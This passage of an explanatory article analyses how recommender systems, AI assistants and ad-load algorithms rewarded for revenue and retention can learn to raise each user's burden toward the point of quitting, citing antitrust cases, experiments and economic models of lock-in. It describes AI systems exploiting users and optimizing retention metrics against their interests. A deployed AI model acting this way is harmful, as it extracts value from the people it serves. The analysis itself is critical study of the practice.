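# AI systems that learn to extract value just below the user's exit threshold

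## What is an exit threshold, and what does it mean to extract value up to it?

An exit threshold is the largest burden that a user of a service will bear before leaving it. The burden is everything the service makes the user put up with, including its price, advertising, delays, lower quality and unwanted persuasion. A company that earns money from every user who stays has a reason to find the threshold, since any extra burden short of it brings in revenue or saves money without losing the customer. Companies have always guessed at where it lies, but software that decides what each person sees can find it for each user by trial and error if its owner rewards it for revenue or for keeping users. Exit-margin optimization means choosing behavior by its effect on who leaves, so that the burden rises toward users' exit thresholds. Recommender systems, which pick the posts and videos in a feed,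 could do this, and so could AI assistants and companion chatbots.

Facebook and Instagram are a simple example. Both apps have always been free to use in the United States, but their ad load, the amount of advertising per unit of use, has gone up. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had sued the apps' owner, Meta, as a monopolist, argued that more ads at an unchanged price of zero amounted to a price increase. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruled for Meta. It reasoned that if Meta could have profited from today's number of ads years ago, it would have shown them then. The court said Meta was probably already giving users "the highest ad load that they would tolerate", and could add more only as the ads improved. An internal Meta slide deck contained the same rule, to increase ad load only when ad quality is increasing.

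That is a judge's inference from the profit motive, supported by documents and testimony. Nobody measured how close any user was to quitting, and one experiment casts doubt on "highest". In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 American Facebook users install a browser extension that cut the ads one group saw by 82%. Over six weeks, that group's time on Facebook rose by only 6%. If ads had brought these users close to quitting, their time would probably have risen more. But the experiment only removed ads, so users might still react sharply to a load above the present one.

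Services that people already pay for are adding ads too. Oberoi (2026), in *No, you're not imagining it*, cites figures from the research firm Ampere Analysis showing that major US streaming services raised their average ad load by 18% between January and August 2026. Netflix raised its ad load by 74% and still showed the fewest ads, while Paramount+ showed more than nine minutes an hour. Only Prime Video reduced its ad load. Companies searching for the exit threshold would raise ad loads like this, but so would a latecomer to advertising catching up with its rivals.

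### The condition for staying

Let v be what the service is worth to a user before counting any burden, and c the burden. The outside option is the best thing the user could do instead (a rival app, a book, nothing at all), and u is its worth. The switching cost, s, is what the user loses or spends by moving: playlists left behind, an hour on the phone, a new set of menus to learn. Put all four in the same unit, say dollars a month, with the one-off cost of moving spread over the months that follow. The user stays as long as

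v − c ≥ u − s

The left side is what the user gets by staying, and the right side is what the user gets by leaving, minus what they lose by switching. Solving for c gives the largest burden the user will accept, which is the exit threshold, v − u + s.

If v = 30, u = 18 and s = 5, leaving is worth 13 and the threshold is 17. The user stays at a burden of 16 and leaves at 18. Changing any of these terms moves the threshold by the same amount. If a rival improves and u rises to 22, the threshold falls from 17 to 13. If instead a new law makes moving free, s drops to 0 and the threshold falls from 17 to 12. A new feature worth 4 raises it from 17 to 21.

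User surplus is what the user gains from the service over the outside option, after subtracting the burden: v − c − u. With the burden at 10, the surplus is 2. At 12 it is zero. Between 12 and 17 it is negative, but the user stays because the loss from staying is smaller than the switching cost, s. At the threshold the surplus is −5, which equals −s. Continued use therefore shows only that the surplus is at least −s. It shows that the user is at least as well off as they would be elsewhere only if the switching cost is zero.

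The inequality describes how people behave, not a calculation they make, and its numbers differ from person to person and from week to week. The provider cannot see these numbers, but it can see retention, the share of users who come back or keep paying in a period, and churn, the share who stop. If 960 of 1,000 subscribers renew this month, retention is 96% and churn is 4%.

Exit can also be partial. People rarely give up a free app altogether, as the District Court pointed out, and apps compete for their next spare moment. The same inequality then applies to the next half hour, with time on TikTok as the outside option. Meta estimated that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok used Facebook 17–26% less as a result. Most of them would still count as monthly Facebook users.

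### Raising the burden and raising the threshold

Suppose the burden is 10 and the threshold is 17. The provider can raise the burden, and sometimes it has a lot of room to do so. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a law firm's summary of the antitrust case over Google's search engine, notes that the court cited an internal study which found that Google could make its search results worse without losing revenue.

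The provider can also move the threshold itself by adding value (which raises v), worsening the alternatives (which lowers u), obstructing exit (which raises s), or changing what the user wants so that the same service feels worth more. In the table, each of these changes is worth 4, and "worth of staying" is v − c.

| Change | Exit threshold | Worth of staying, burden at 10 | Worth of staying, burden at the threshold |
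|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 | 13 |
| Add value (v = 34) | 21 | 24 | 13 |
| Worsen alternatives (u = 14) | 21 | 20 | 9 |
| Obstruct exit (s = 9) | 21 | 20 | 9 |
| Change wants (v feels like 34) | 21 | 24 by the new wants, 20 by the old | 13 by the new wants, 9 by the old |

All four changes raise the threshold to 21, so a provider that looks only at who stays can't tell them apart. But they affect the user very differently. Only adding value clearly helps, and that benefit disappears if the burden then rises to the new threshold, because the user ends up at 13, the same as with a burden of 17 before the improvement.

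The FTC's case against Meta centered on the allegation that Meta had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to eliminate alternatives its users might switch to. The court never decided whether this was true, because it found that Meta does not hold a monopoly now.

Adding value and changing what users want are hard to tell apart in practice. Meta tested Reels, its feed of short videos, by giving it to most Instagram users and withholding it from a control group. Users with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. The court saw this as a company "giving its customers what they want," and it may well have been. The test recorded time spent and departures, and a habit that users would rather not have formed could have affected both in the same way.

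### How a system can learn this without anyone intending it

A system can find users' exit thresholds without being programmed to look for them. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among a few options, such as showing two ads or three, tracks what each one earns, and picks the better earner more often while still sometimes trying the others. If three ads earn more and few people leave, the algorithm settles on three. Reinforcement learning extends this to long sequences of choices. The system learns a policy that raises its total reward over time, so a user's departure, which ends a stream of revenue, counts against the choices that came before it. Such a system adds burden where users tolerate it and eases off where they start to leave, and how far below the threshold it stops depends on how much revenue each departure loses. A/B testing can find the threshold without a learning algorithm.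 Teams, including those that make AI assistants, give random groups of users different versions of a product and keep the version with the best numbers. After fifty rounds, the product reflects fifty small discoveries about what users will tolerate, though each engineer saw only a modest improvement in the numbers.

*Ad-load Balancing via Off-policy Learning in a Content Marketplace* (2023) describes a working system that learns how many ads to put in a feed. It learns "off-policy", meaning from records of how users reacted under earlier settings. Going from no ads to two in each batch of posts lowered users' satisfaction and raised ad views, clicks and short-term revenue. Users were also more likely to abandon the feed right after an ad, and the effects differed from user to user. To learn to extract value up to the exit threshold, a system needs little more than a payoff from burdening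 users, a signal when they leave, and differences between them that it can exploit. The system in the paper was meant to balance revenue against satisfaction. If its reward included only revenue and departures, satisfaction would count only when an unhappy user left.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways customers respond when a service gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain to the company or anyone else who might act, which he called voice. When customers leave, the company loses revenue without being told why. Complaints explain the problem, but they take effort and work only if somebody listens.

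Leaving and complaining interact. People who cannot easily leave have more reason to complain, while the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, after which they no longer complain. Beard, Macher and Mayo's *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* showed that in theory complaints could rise or fall with competition. Their data on local telephone service gave considerable support to Hirschman's conjecture.

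A metric that counts only exits leaves out voice. In the example above, it counts a user with a burden of 10 and a user with a burden of 16.9 as equally "retained." The first user has a small surplus while the second is very close to quitting, and a complaint may be the only outward sign of the difference.

*YouTube viewers report aggressive new ad surge* (Siddiqui, 2026) collects complaints that YouTube users posted in July 2026 about seeing three ads in a row instead of two, or an interruption every three to four minutes. These are anecdotes, and nobody has measured how common the change was. Many of these users were considering an ad blocker or a paid upgrade. Neither counts as churn, and the upgrade registers as a success.

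The Meta trial included a dispute over how much weight user complaints deserve. Users' ratings of Meta in its own surveys had fallen over the years. The FTC argued that these less satisfied users had not cut back on the apps, and that this showed they had no alternative. The District Court disagreed, reasoning that users had been moving to TikTok and YouTube in large numbers and that the surveys mostly tracked news coverage of the company. Sentiment rose, for example, when Mark Zuckerberg promised to give away much of his fortune. That is a fair reason to distrust those surveys. The court also cited a Meta study that did not detect consistent effects of sentiment on engagement or ad revenue. That result is also a concern, because if unhappiness does not affect the metrics a system learns from, the system will not learn to avoid causing it.

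Averages can also hide departures. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports a randomized test in which the heaviest ad load raised revenue per user by 43% over the control group. Fewer users stayed active, but searches per user rose by 3.3%, possibly because the people who searched least had left.

### What would make this different from ordinary selling

Most sellers charge what they think the customer will pay. The court found it "mostly true" that Meta shows more ads to users who it predicts will cut their usage less, but was unimpressed. Economists call this price discrimination, charging different customers different prices for the same thing, as with student tickets, senior discounts and last-minute air fares. Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer, acknowledged at trial that a "dynamic ad load" tool existed but denied that it could single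 out people inclined to share with friends, according to the legal news service MLex.

Users may even benefit from a personalized ad load. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that differences between users explained 67% of the daily variation in Facebook's ad load, as one would expect if the platform sets a personal "attention price." Yet in their simulations, users did better under this system than under a flat subscription, because people mind paying money far more than they mind ads. They conclude that the model does not appear to rest on exploitation. This depends on the large assumption that content quality stays the same, when the platform could also let it slip.

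An airline traveler can compare fares, but a Facebook user can't compare ad loads because none are posted. The seller also no longer has to guess from crude categories like "student." *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes how Snap, the company behind Snapchat, withholds certain ads from test groups and uses the results to estimate how much each ad product reduces each person's engagement. Snap runs 18 such models every week on hundreds of millions of users. Its stated aim is to improve the experience and keep people engaged for longer, and sensitive users may well see fewer ads as a result, but the same estimates also identify the users who will put up with more.

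In exit-margin optimization, the burden on a person would depend on how hard it is for them to leave, even when the service and the cost of providing it stay the same. For example, two people might use the same app and dislike ads equally, but only one has ten years of photographs stored in it. If a system learns to show that person more ads, it is taking advantage of how hard the photographs make it to leave. Meta's practice fits half of this description, since the ads do go to the people least likely to cut back. But some of those people may hardly notice the ads, in which case the burden on them is light, while others may notice every ad and have no better alternative.

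## How close to the threshold would a profit-maximizing system go?

A provider that knew every user's exit threshold would set each user's burden exactly there. In practice it has to guess, and guessing slightly too high loses the user and all their future revenue. Johari and Schmit (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, worked out how a provider should guess in the simplest case. In one of their examples, a news site gains from sending more emails until the reader unsubscribes. In another, an electric utility saves money by turning down its customers' air conditioning at peak times until they quit the program.

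Johari and Schmit found that, under simple assumptions, the most profitable burden to place on a user is the same on the first day as on the last. Even a provider that cares only about money would therefore be wrong to follow the obvious plan of starting low and raising the burden for as long as the user stays. Still, people often describe services as getting gradually worse, as they would under that plan. In the online discussions of "AI slop" (mass-produced, low-quality AI content) covered by *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), people described platforms as decaying over time and partly blamed companies for putting monetization ahead of users' experience.

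### Why the best burden is constant

In the model, each user has a hidden threshold, θ. The provider doesn't know θ, but it knows F(x), the share of users whose threshold is below x. In every period it chooses a burden, x. If x is above θ, the user leaves forever and the provider earns nothing more from them. Otherwise the user stays and the provider earns r(x), which grows with the burden. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much next period's revenue counts compared with this period's, so a patient provider has a γ close to 1. The provider tries to maximize its average discounted revenue per user.

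If a user's threshold never changes, the best policy is to impose the same burden in every period:

x* = argmax r(x)(1 − F(x))

This is the burden that earns the most in a single period, after subtracting the people it drives away.

Suppose the provider plans to impose a burden of y today and a heavier burden, z, tomorrow. Users whose threshold is below y will leave today under either burden, so today's choice matters only for the rest. Those users will still be there tomorrow, and the provider has already chosen z as the best burden for them. It must also be the best burden for them today, so starting with y gives up revenue. The same argument applies to any planned increase. Lowering the burden later doesn't help either, because the remaining users have already shown that they will bear more.

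The optimal burden, x*, does not depend on the discount factor. If the burden never falls, the users who remain in period t are those whose thresholds are at least that period's burden, x_t. Before discounting, the period therefore brings in r(x_t)(1 − F(x_t)) per original user. Setting the burden at x* maximizes this amount in every period, and discounting changes only how much each period counts. In this model, a company that plans for the long run imposes the same burden on its users as one that considers only the current period.

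For example, suppose r(x) = x, so that the provider gains exactly what the user bears, and thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a burden of x, a share 1 − x of users stay and the provider earns x(1 − x) per original user, which is highest at x = 0.5. Half the users then leave immediately, and the provider earns 0.25 per original user per period. With no switching cost, a remaining user with threshold θ has a surplus of θ − 0.5, which averages 0.125 across all original users, counting those who left as zero.

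The remaining users all have thresholds of at least 0.5, and the average is 0.75, so the typical user is far from quitting, although a few are right at the edge. If the system raised extraction to 0.6, one in five of the remaining users would leave, and revenue per user, counting those who left, would fall from 0.5 to 0.48.

Board and Pycia (2014), in *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture*, also find a constant price, but with customers who think ahead. According to the Coase conjecture, a monopolist may have to sell cheaply because buyers can wait for it to cut its price. In Board and Pycia's model, buyers can also give up at any time and take an outside option. The only equilibrium is then for the seller to charge the monopoly price in every period.

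### Patience that varies from day to day

A person who puts up with three ads on a Sunday afternoon may not put up with them when running late. Johari and Schmit also consider the opposite extreme from a fixed threshold, where each user's threshold is redrawn at random every period. A user who stayed yesterday could then leave today even if the burden hasn't changed.

Let V be what a user is worth to the provider at the start of a period. With probability 1 − F(x) the user stays, and the provider earns r(x) now and keeps a user worth γV. So V = (1 − F(x))(r(x) + γV). Solving for V and choosing the best x gives

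x* = argmax r(x)(1 − F(x)) / (1 − γ(1 − F(x)))

The best burden is still constant, since a user's staying through one period gives no information about their tolerance in the next. But it now depends on the discount factor, because every period at a given burden brings a new risk of losing the user. In the uniform example, the best burden falls from 0.5 to about 0.24 with γ = 0.9, and to about 0.09 with γ = 0.99. A provider that ignores the future would still choose 0.5. So a patient provider does treat users more gently if their tolerance is unpredictable, though even at 0.24, almost a quarter of the remaining users leave in every period.

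Most real users are probably in between, with a fairly steady tolerance and some good and bad days. Johari and Schmit model this as a fixed threshold plus random noise. In their model, the best burden generally does rise over time. A user who stays for many periods is probably tolerant, so the provider can safely ask for more. It can't start with the heavier burden, as it could with fixed thresholds, because that would drive away some people who would have stayed at the lighter one.

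The gain from raising the burden may be small. In the uniform example, if noise moves a threshold by at most 0.01 in either direction and γ = 0.9, Johari and Schmit's bound implies that some constant burden comes within 0.2 of the best possible total, which is about 2.5. A constant burden also does well when the noise is large compared with the differences between users, because staying then reveals little about a user's tolerance. *From Bottom of the Barrel to Cream of the Crop* (Tirole, 2016) studies this kind of selection more generally, in settings where only the most motivated people remain, and gives conditions under which the original terms remain the best.

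### Users who object before they leave

In the model so far, the provider learns that it went too far only when the user leaves. Real users often give some warning. Someone who gets too many push notifications can turn them off, but is more likely to ignore them. In Johari and Schmit's "soft" version of the model, when the provider crosses a user's threshold, the user stays with probability p. The provider earns nothing from that user in that period, but it learns that the burden was too heavy.

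Experimenting is now profitable. The provider tries a burden, goes higher if the user accepts it and lower if the user objects, narrowing the range where the threshold could lie. At some point it stops and keeps to the heaviest burden the user has accepted. Johari and Schmit prove that the provider stops experimenting in this way under fairly general conditions. It does so even when p = 1, meaning nobody ever leaves, because each objection still costs a period's revenue.

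In the uniform example, suppose the user has accepted a burden of l and the provider knows that the threshold is below u. Another test is worthwhile only if u − l is greater than l(1 − γp). With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the provider stops once u is no more than 1.55 times l. A user with a threshold of 0.9 who has accepted 0.65 without ever objecting will therefore never face a heavier burden, because the possible gain is too small to justify the risk of losing a user who reliably brings in 0.65. Johari and Schmit's computed policy for the same values also rises at first for such a user but never comes close to 0.9.

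The opening burden depends on how forgiving users are. If they almost never leave after one bad experience, the provider starts above 0.5, at a level suited to the most tolerant users, and lowers it for the rest. If they usually leave and the provider is patient, it starts below 0.5. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a recommender that must learn a user's type before a bad recommendation drives the user away. In a broad range of cases, the best policy stops experimenting after a finite number of recommendations.

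*Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience* (Rangi, Franceschetti and Tran-Thanh, 2021) instead gives each user a patience budget, the number of threshold crossings the user will forgive. With a budget of zero, this is Johari and Schmit's original model, and the best burden is constant. With a larger budget, the system can search for the user's threshold. If a user accepts a burden of 0.3 and objects to 0.6, the threshold is somewhere between them, and further tests narrow the range. Once the range is small enough, the system stays at its lower end, just under the threshold.

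The algorithm from Rangi and colleagues experiments on a small group of users to learn how thresholds vary, then applies the results to everyone else while continuing to adjust to each person's reactions. It needs no prior information about the population and works even without feedback from users every time. The size of the group grows with the two-thirds power of the number of users, so for a million users it would be about 10,000, give or take a constant factor. Rangi and colleagues note that employers face the same problem, since companies typically push employees to work as hard as they can within their comfort zones without knowing where those zones end.

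Closing an ad, disliking a video and ignoring an email all count as feedback in this model. Such signals may get users with a low threshold better treatment, as people usually expect. A person who can bear a burden of only 0.2 would leave at once under a uniform burden of 0.5, but might stay if the system reacts to an early objection. For more tolerant users, the same signals let a revenue-maximizing system find out how much more burden it can add, which it cannot do with a user who leaves without warning.

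### How much the provider knows about each person

A provider may also have useful data about each user from the start, as a music service like Pandora might when it sets ad loads for individual listeners. In the uniform example, suppose the data show only whether a user's threshold is above or below 0.5. The best burden for the upper group is still 0.5, and everyone in that group stays. The best burden for the lower group is 0.25, which half of them accept. Three quarters of all users now stay, revenue rises from 0.25 to 0.3125, and user surplus rises from 0.125 to 0.156. Nobody is worse off, since the upper group's burden is unchanged and some of the people who would have left now have a service worth using.

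More precise data reverse this benefit. The table groups users into threshold ranges of equal width, and its figures are calculated on the assumption that the provider picks the most profitable burden for each group. Revenue and surplus are per original user per period.

| What the provider knows | Share who stay | Revenue | User surplus | Average distance below the threshold, for those who stay |
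|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Which of 2 groups | 75% | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.21 |
| Which of 3 groups | 83% | 0.361 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| Which of 10 groups | 95% | 0.453 | 0.046 | 0.05 |
| The exact threshold | 100% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With three groups, total user surplus returns to its starting level, but the third of users with the highest thresholds bear 0.67 instead of 0.5. With ten groups, most of the surplus is gone. When the provider knows every threshold exactly, everyone stays and nobody is better off than they would be without the service.

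The provider's uncertainty protects users here. In every group except the lowest, the provider sets the burden at the bottom of the group's range, so the average user's surplus is half the width of that range. If the provider halves its uncertainty about these users, it also halves what they gain from the service on average.

Even a coarse split helps users only if the cutoff is in the right place. A cutoff of 0.5 is best for them, but a provider free to choose would set it at two thirds, because that raises revenue to 0.333. User surplus would then be 0.111, which is less than with no personalization.

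The example also assumes that the provider gains exactly what the user loses, as it would with a price. But delays and intrusive ads can hurt users far more than they benefit the provider. If the provider gained less than half of what users lost, exact personalization would leave users with no net gain and make the combined gain of users and provider smaller than under a single burden for everyone.

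### How far segmentation can go in either direction

*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) works out the full range of possible outcomes for ordinary prices when a monopolist divides its customers into segments and charges each segment the most profitable price. Consumers can't end up with a negative surplus, since they can refuse to buy. The seller can't earn less than it would by charging everyone the same price. The two sides together can't gain more than the total value of the good to everyone who wants it, minus the cost of making it. The paper proves that every outcome within these limits is possible with some way of segmenting the market. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (2026) corrects a supporting claim about segments with random prices and finds that almost all of the main result survives.

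In the uniform example, the provider would earn 0.25 whether users got nothing or as much as 0.25, which is twice their surplus under a single burden. If users got nothing, that 0.25 would be wasted.

The best segments for consumers mix people who value the good differently. Bergemann and colleagues illustrate this with equal numbers of people who value a good at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The most profitable single price is 3, which earns the seller 1.8 per person and leaves consumers with a surplus of 0.6 per person. Suppose instead that the seller can set a separate price for a segment containing 36% of the population, made up of everyone with a value of 1 and a few people from each higher value. The proportions are chosen so that selling to the whole segment at 1 earns exactly as much as selling to a third of it at 3. The seller is therefore willing to charge 1, and the people with higher values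 pay less than they would have. People in a second mixed segment pay 2, and everyone else pays 3. Everyone now buys, the seller still earns 1.8 per person, and consumers' surplus doubles to 1.2.

This works only if the seller chooses the lower price when two prices are equally profitable. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) points out that in some markets, the same segments give buyers the largest possible surplus if the seller always picks the lowest of its equally profitable prices, and no surplus if it always picks the highest.

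The outcome also depends on who does the segmenting. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that gives its data to sellers in whatever form is best for consumers, perhaps because of pressure from regulators. A company that uses the data to set its own prices, or its own ad load, has no reason to mix people in this way and would rather know each person's threshold exactly. Consumers also couldn't bring about the better outcome just by reporting their values honestly. That outcome requires putting people with identical values in different segments at different prices, so each of them would have a reason to misreport their value, even to a benevolent intermediary.

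Segmentation can look worse for consumers when the seller can adjust quality as well as price. *Screening and Segmenting*, by Heumann, Bergemann and Wang, models a monopolist that varies both across segments and identifies conditions under which any segmentation harms consumers.

All of these results depend on the mix of customers, which a regulator seldom knows. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, considers what could happen if the regulator knew only the range of possible values. If values can be anything up to 1, consumers can never get more than about 0.37 each, whatever the population and however the seller segments it. If the seller earns 0.25, consumers can get at most about 0.35, compared with 0.25 when values are evenly spread. The populations that give consumers this much do so without any segmentation. They have just enough high-value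 customers at each level to make all the higher prices equally profitable, so the seller has no reason to prefer a high price to a low one.

### Quality for the user who is about to leave

A provider that imposes the same burden on everyone also has skewed incentives about what to improve. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traces the problem to missing information in prices. A monopolist gains from better quality to the extent that it can raise its price without losing the marginal customer, who is almost indifferent between buying and not buying. The price doesn't show how much everyone else values quality, so a regulator who wants to know the average value of an improvement across all customers can't learn it from the market.

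Suppose an app has 1,000 users who all bear the same burden. 900 have used it for years and are far from leaving, while 100 are newcomers at their exit thresholds. Better search through old messages would be worth 4 to each long-time user and nothing to the newcomers. The total benefit would be 3,600, but the provider couldn't raise the burden without losing the newcomers, so it has little reason to build the feature. A livelier welcome screen might be worth 1 to each newcomer and nothing to anyone else. The total benefit would be only 100, but the provider could then raise the burden by 1 for all 1,000 users. It would pay up to 1,000 to build the screen, and the 900 long-time users would be worse off.

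An A/B test that measures retention has the same bias, because it registers a change only if the change makes someone stay or leave. It would show no effect from the better search and a gain from the welcome screen. If the provider could set a separate burden for each person, it would build the better search after all, because it could then raise the burden on the long-time users by 4, leaving them no better off.

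### When the burden should rise

Johari and Schmit's constant burden depends on the provider knowing how thresholds vary across users. A provider that doesn't know this has to find out, and one way is to push some users until they leave. Johari and Schmit simulated 2,000 users with evenly spread thresholds and compared several learning strategies. The one that lost the least revenue first measured the thresholds of 110 users, in effect by gradually raising the burden on each until they quit, and then applied the best constant burden to the rest. (It had the advantage of being given the relationship between burden and revenue.) Only the users in that sample would have seen the steady decline that people complain about.

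The model also assumes that people who leave never come back. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's satisfaction rises or falls with experience and determines how likely they are to open the app. Suppose this likelihood changes in steps, so that small changes in satisfaction usually make no difference but at certain points the user starts to come less often. Suppose too that content which earns more satisfies less, in a fixed proportion. The best policy then takes one of two forms. The app may bring the user's satisfaction to the lowest level that still sustains a given amount of use and hold it there. Or it may show the most lucrative content from the start and let satisfaction fall without limit. In the second case, the user's experience gets steadily worse even though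 the burden never changes.

Calvano and colleagues also find that making it harder for users to return to an app after they leave lowers its revenue but can increase how much people use it. Usage can rise because the company has more to lose from annoying users, so it treats them better.

A competitor's response can matter more than any of this. Suppose a rival offers an equally good service with a burden of 0.2. The exit-threshold formula then implies that no user will bear more than 0.2 plus the cost of switching, however much they value the service. If the rival cuts its burden whenever the provider raises its own, each increase also lowers users' exit thresholds. Users can also affect one another. In *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025), platforms depend on what their users post, and heavier advertising can drive out the people who care most about quality. The content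 then gets worse, which gives others a reason to leave. A provider that depends on user content should therefore keep its burden well below the level that looks most profitable when it considers each user separately.

Finally, the most profitable burden rises when thresholds do, as when switching costs grow or the alternatives get worse. Worsening alternatives may partly explain the recent increases at streaming services. Each service that adds ads becomes a less attractive alternative to the others, so the others' subscribers will put up with more. If viewers' thresholds were fixed and the companies already knew how they varied, the companies would in theory have no reason to add ads a few at a time.

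## How do switching costs and inertia raise the threshold?

Each dollar of switching cost raises the exit threshold by a dollar, but only for customers a company already has. Before customers are locked in, companies compete for them, knowing that each one will be worth more later. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys economic research on both stages together. If competition for new customers is strong enough, companies can end up compensating them in advance for what they lose after they are locked in.

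### Bargains, then rip-offs

Two identical companies sell a service that costs them 10 per period to provide. A customer needs it for two periods and would lose 4 by changing companies in between. Neither company can commit to its second-period price.

In the second period, the rival can't profitably charge less than 10, so the customer's current company can charge just under 14. (In the formula, the outside option is worth v − 10, so the threshold is v − (v − 10) + 4 = 14.) Both companies expect whoever signs the customer up to make a profit of 4 later, so each is willing to lose up to 4 now, and competition pushes the first price down to 6. The customer pays 6 and then 14, a total of 20, the same as if switching were free and the price were 10 in both periods.

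Farrell and Klemperer call this "bargains followed by ripoffs". Banks offer gifts to people who open an account, and printer makers sell cheap printers that need expensive ink. In the simplest models, the early bargain exactly compensates buyers for the later ripoff (Klemperer 2005, *Network Effects and Switching Costs*). This is a serious objection to treating lock-in as a harm. In these models, even customers who don't expect the price to rise are compensated, because competition between companies sets the first price regardless of what customers foresee.

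Over a longer relationship, the later price may hardly seem excessive. Farrell and Klemperer also describe a market with many periods, where new companies can enter freely. Suppose each customer has a 90% chance of still needing the service next period, and ignore discounting. New customers then pay 6.4 and existing ones pay 10.4. Existing customers pay 4 more than new ones, but only 0.4 more than the service costs, because they could always switch to another company's introductory offer. They stay for nine more periods on average, so the extra 0.4 per period adds up to the initial discount of 3.6.

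### Can switching costs lower prices?

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, argue that switching costs can lower prices overall. In their model, a customer is loyal to one brand but sometimes buys another because tastes vary from one purchase to the next. Each company has a reason to charge its loyal customers more, but it also has a reason to cut its price, because a sale today makes the customer more likely to come back.

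In the main example, which has two companies, the average price first falls as switching costs grow. It rises above its original level only when the switching cost is more than 4, which is eight times what the product costs to make. With a switching cost of 3, the customer stays loyal 77% of the time and still pays less on average than if switching were free.

To find out whether real switching costs are in this range, Dubé and colleagues studied household purchases of refrigerated orange juice and margarine. People behaved as if changing brands cost them 15–60% of the purchase price. In the simulations in the 2009 version of *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, costs of that size lowered prices by up to 18%, and prices did not rise even when switching cost about as much as the product. Cabral (2008) argues in *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices* that this effect is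 fairly general as long as switching costs are small.

I would be a stretch to conclude that lock-in is good for customers.

In simulations by Dubé and colleagues, the effect of switching costs on prices depends on the setup. Switching costs raised the price when the products were identical, and prices rose with every increase in switching costs when the companies ignored the future. Rhodes (2013) finds that switching costs are more likely to raise prices in the short run than in the long run.

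Real prices went the other way in at least one market. In *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, Viard found that AT&T and MCI cut their prices after American businesses became able to keep their toll-free 800 numbers when changing phone companies, with bigger cuts on larger contracts. The market was growing fast, so both companies had good reason to compete for new customers, yet lock-in had apparently been keeping prices up. A shopper who picks a different orange juice loses little, while a business that gives up a number printed on all its advertising could lose a lot. Users of a digital service probably vary just as widely in how much they would lose by switching.

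### When the early discount doesn't pay users back

Farrell and Klemperer doubt that real markets work as neatly as the two-period model. One problem is that prices usually can't go below zero. If the service costs 1 to provide and the switching cost is 4, full compensation requires a first price of −3. A company that paid people to sign up would attract many who took the money and left. So companies charge nothing at first and may spend the rest of their expected profit on advertising and marketing, which does little for the people they will later charge more. The same limit applies to apps and assistants that are already free at the start.

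Buyers' foresight matters once the companies differ. Suppose company A's costs stay at 10, but company B's will fall to 8 in the second period. If A wins the customer, it can later charge 12, which is B's cost plus the switching cost of 4. If B wins, it can later charge 14. A will therefore charge as little as 8 in the first period. A customer who looks ahead sees that A would cost 20 over both periods (8 plus 12), and will choose B only if B's first price is 6 or less. A customer who looks only at today's price will accept B's offer at just under 8 and pay almost 22 in total.

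Competition for new users can also be weak. A company that has to charge everyone the same price must choose between a high price, which earns more from its existing customers, and a low one, which attracts new customers. The more customers it already has, the more it gains from a high price. Farrell and Klemperer call companies with many existing customers "fat cats". Rivals may be content to let a fat cat keep its customers, since it competes less aggressively while it is profiting from them. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs usually raise prices and profits in such markets, though Dubé and colleagues' results count against this where lock-in is mild.

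Switching costs that grow with use create a different problem, because companies set the introductory price before they know who will become a heavy user. Suppose half of new customers become light users with a switching cost of 2, half become heavy users with a switching cost of 6, and the company can later charge each person accordingly. Its second-period profit averages 4 per customer, so competition still pushes the first price to 6. Light users then pay 6 and 12, or 18 in total, while heavy users pay 6 and 16, or 22. The introductory discount repays customers as a group for the higher prices later, but heavy users subsidize light users.

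Farrell and Klemperer note that companies can exploit locked-in customers with low quality instead of high prices, and that quality is hard to specify in a contract. For example, a two-year price guarantee doesn't protect a subscriber against more ads or slower answers.

### Subscribers who stay without deciding to

In all of these models, customers compare their options every period, but many subscribers don't. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses card replacements to estimate how many people keep paying for something they would not choose again. A subscription normally renews if the subscriber does nothing, but when a bank replaces an expired or missing credit or debit card, the subscription usually ends unless the subscriber gives the service the new card details.

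The researchers used transactions made on a large American payment card network between August 2017 and December 2021 to study ten large subscription services, in categories including entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers. Their data agreement prevents them from naming the services. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions held by people whose cards were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up.

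At all ten services, cancellations jumped around the time cards were replaced. On average, 8% of the original subscribers left in each month of the two-month replacement window, compared with 2% in other months. Some people could have moved the subscription to another card, which would look like a cancellation in the data. But grocery and gas purchases on the new card returned to their previous level, so people had not generally stopped using it.

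Einav and colleagues then fitted two models to the data. In the inattention model, subscribers think about the service only in some months, and in those months they cancel if it is worth less to them than its price. The chance that they think about it in a given month averaged 18%, ranging from about 4% to 50% across the services. In the switching-cost model, subscribers think about the service every month, but canceling takes effort, unless their payment card has changed, in which case renewing does. The researchers used each model to simulate ten years of revenue with and without inertia.

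| | Inattention | Switching costs |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in revenue due to inertia | 87% | 120% |
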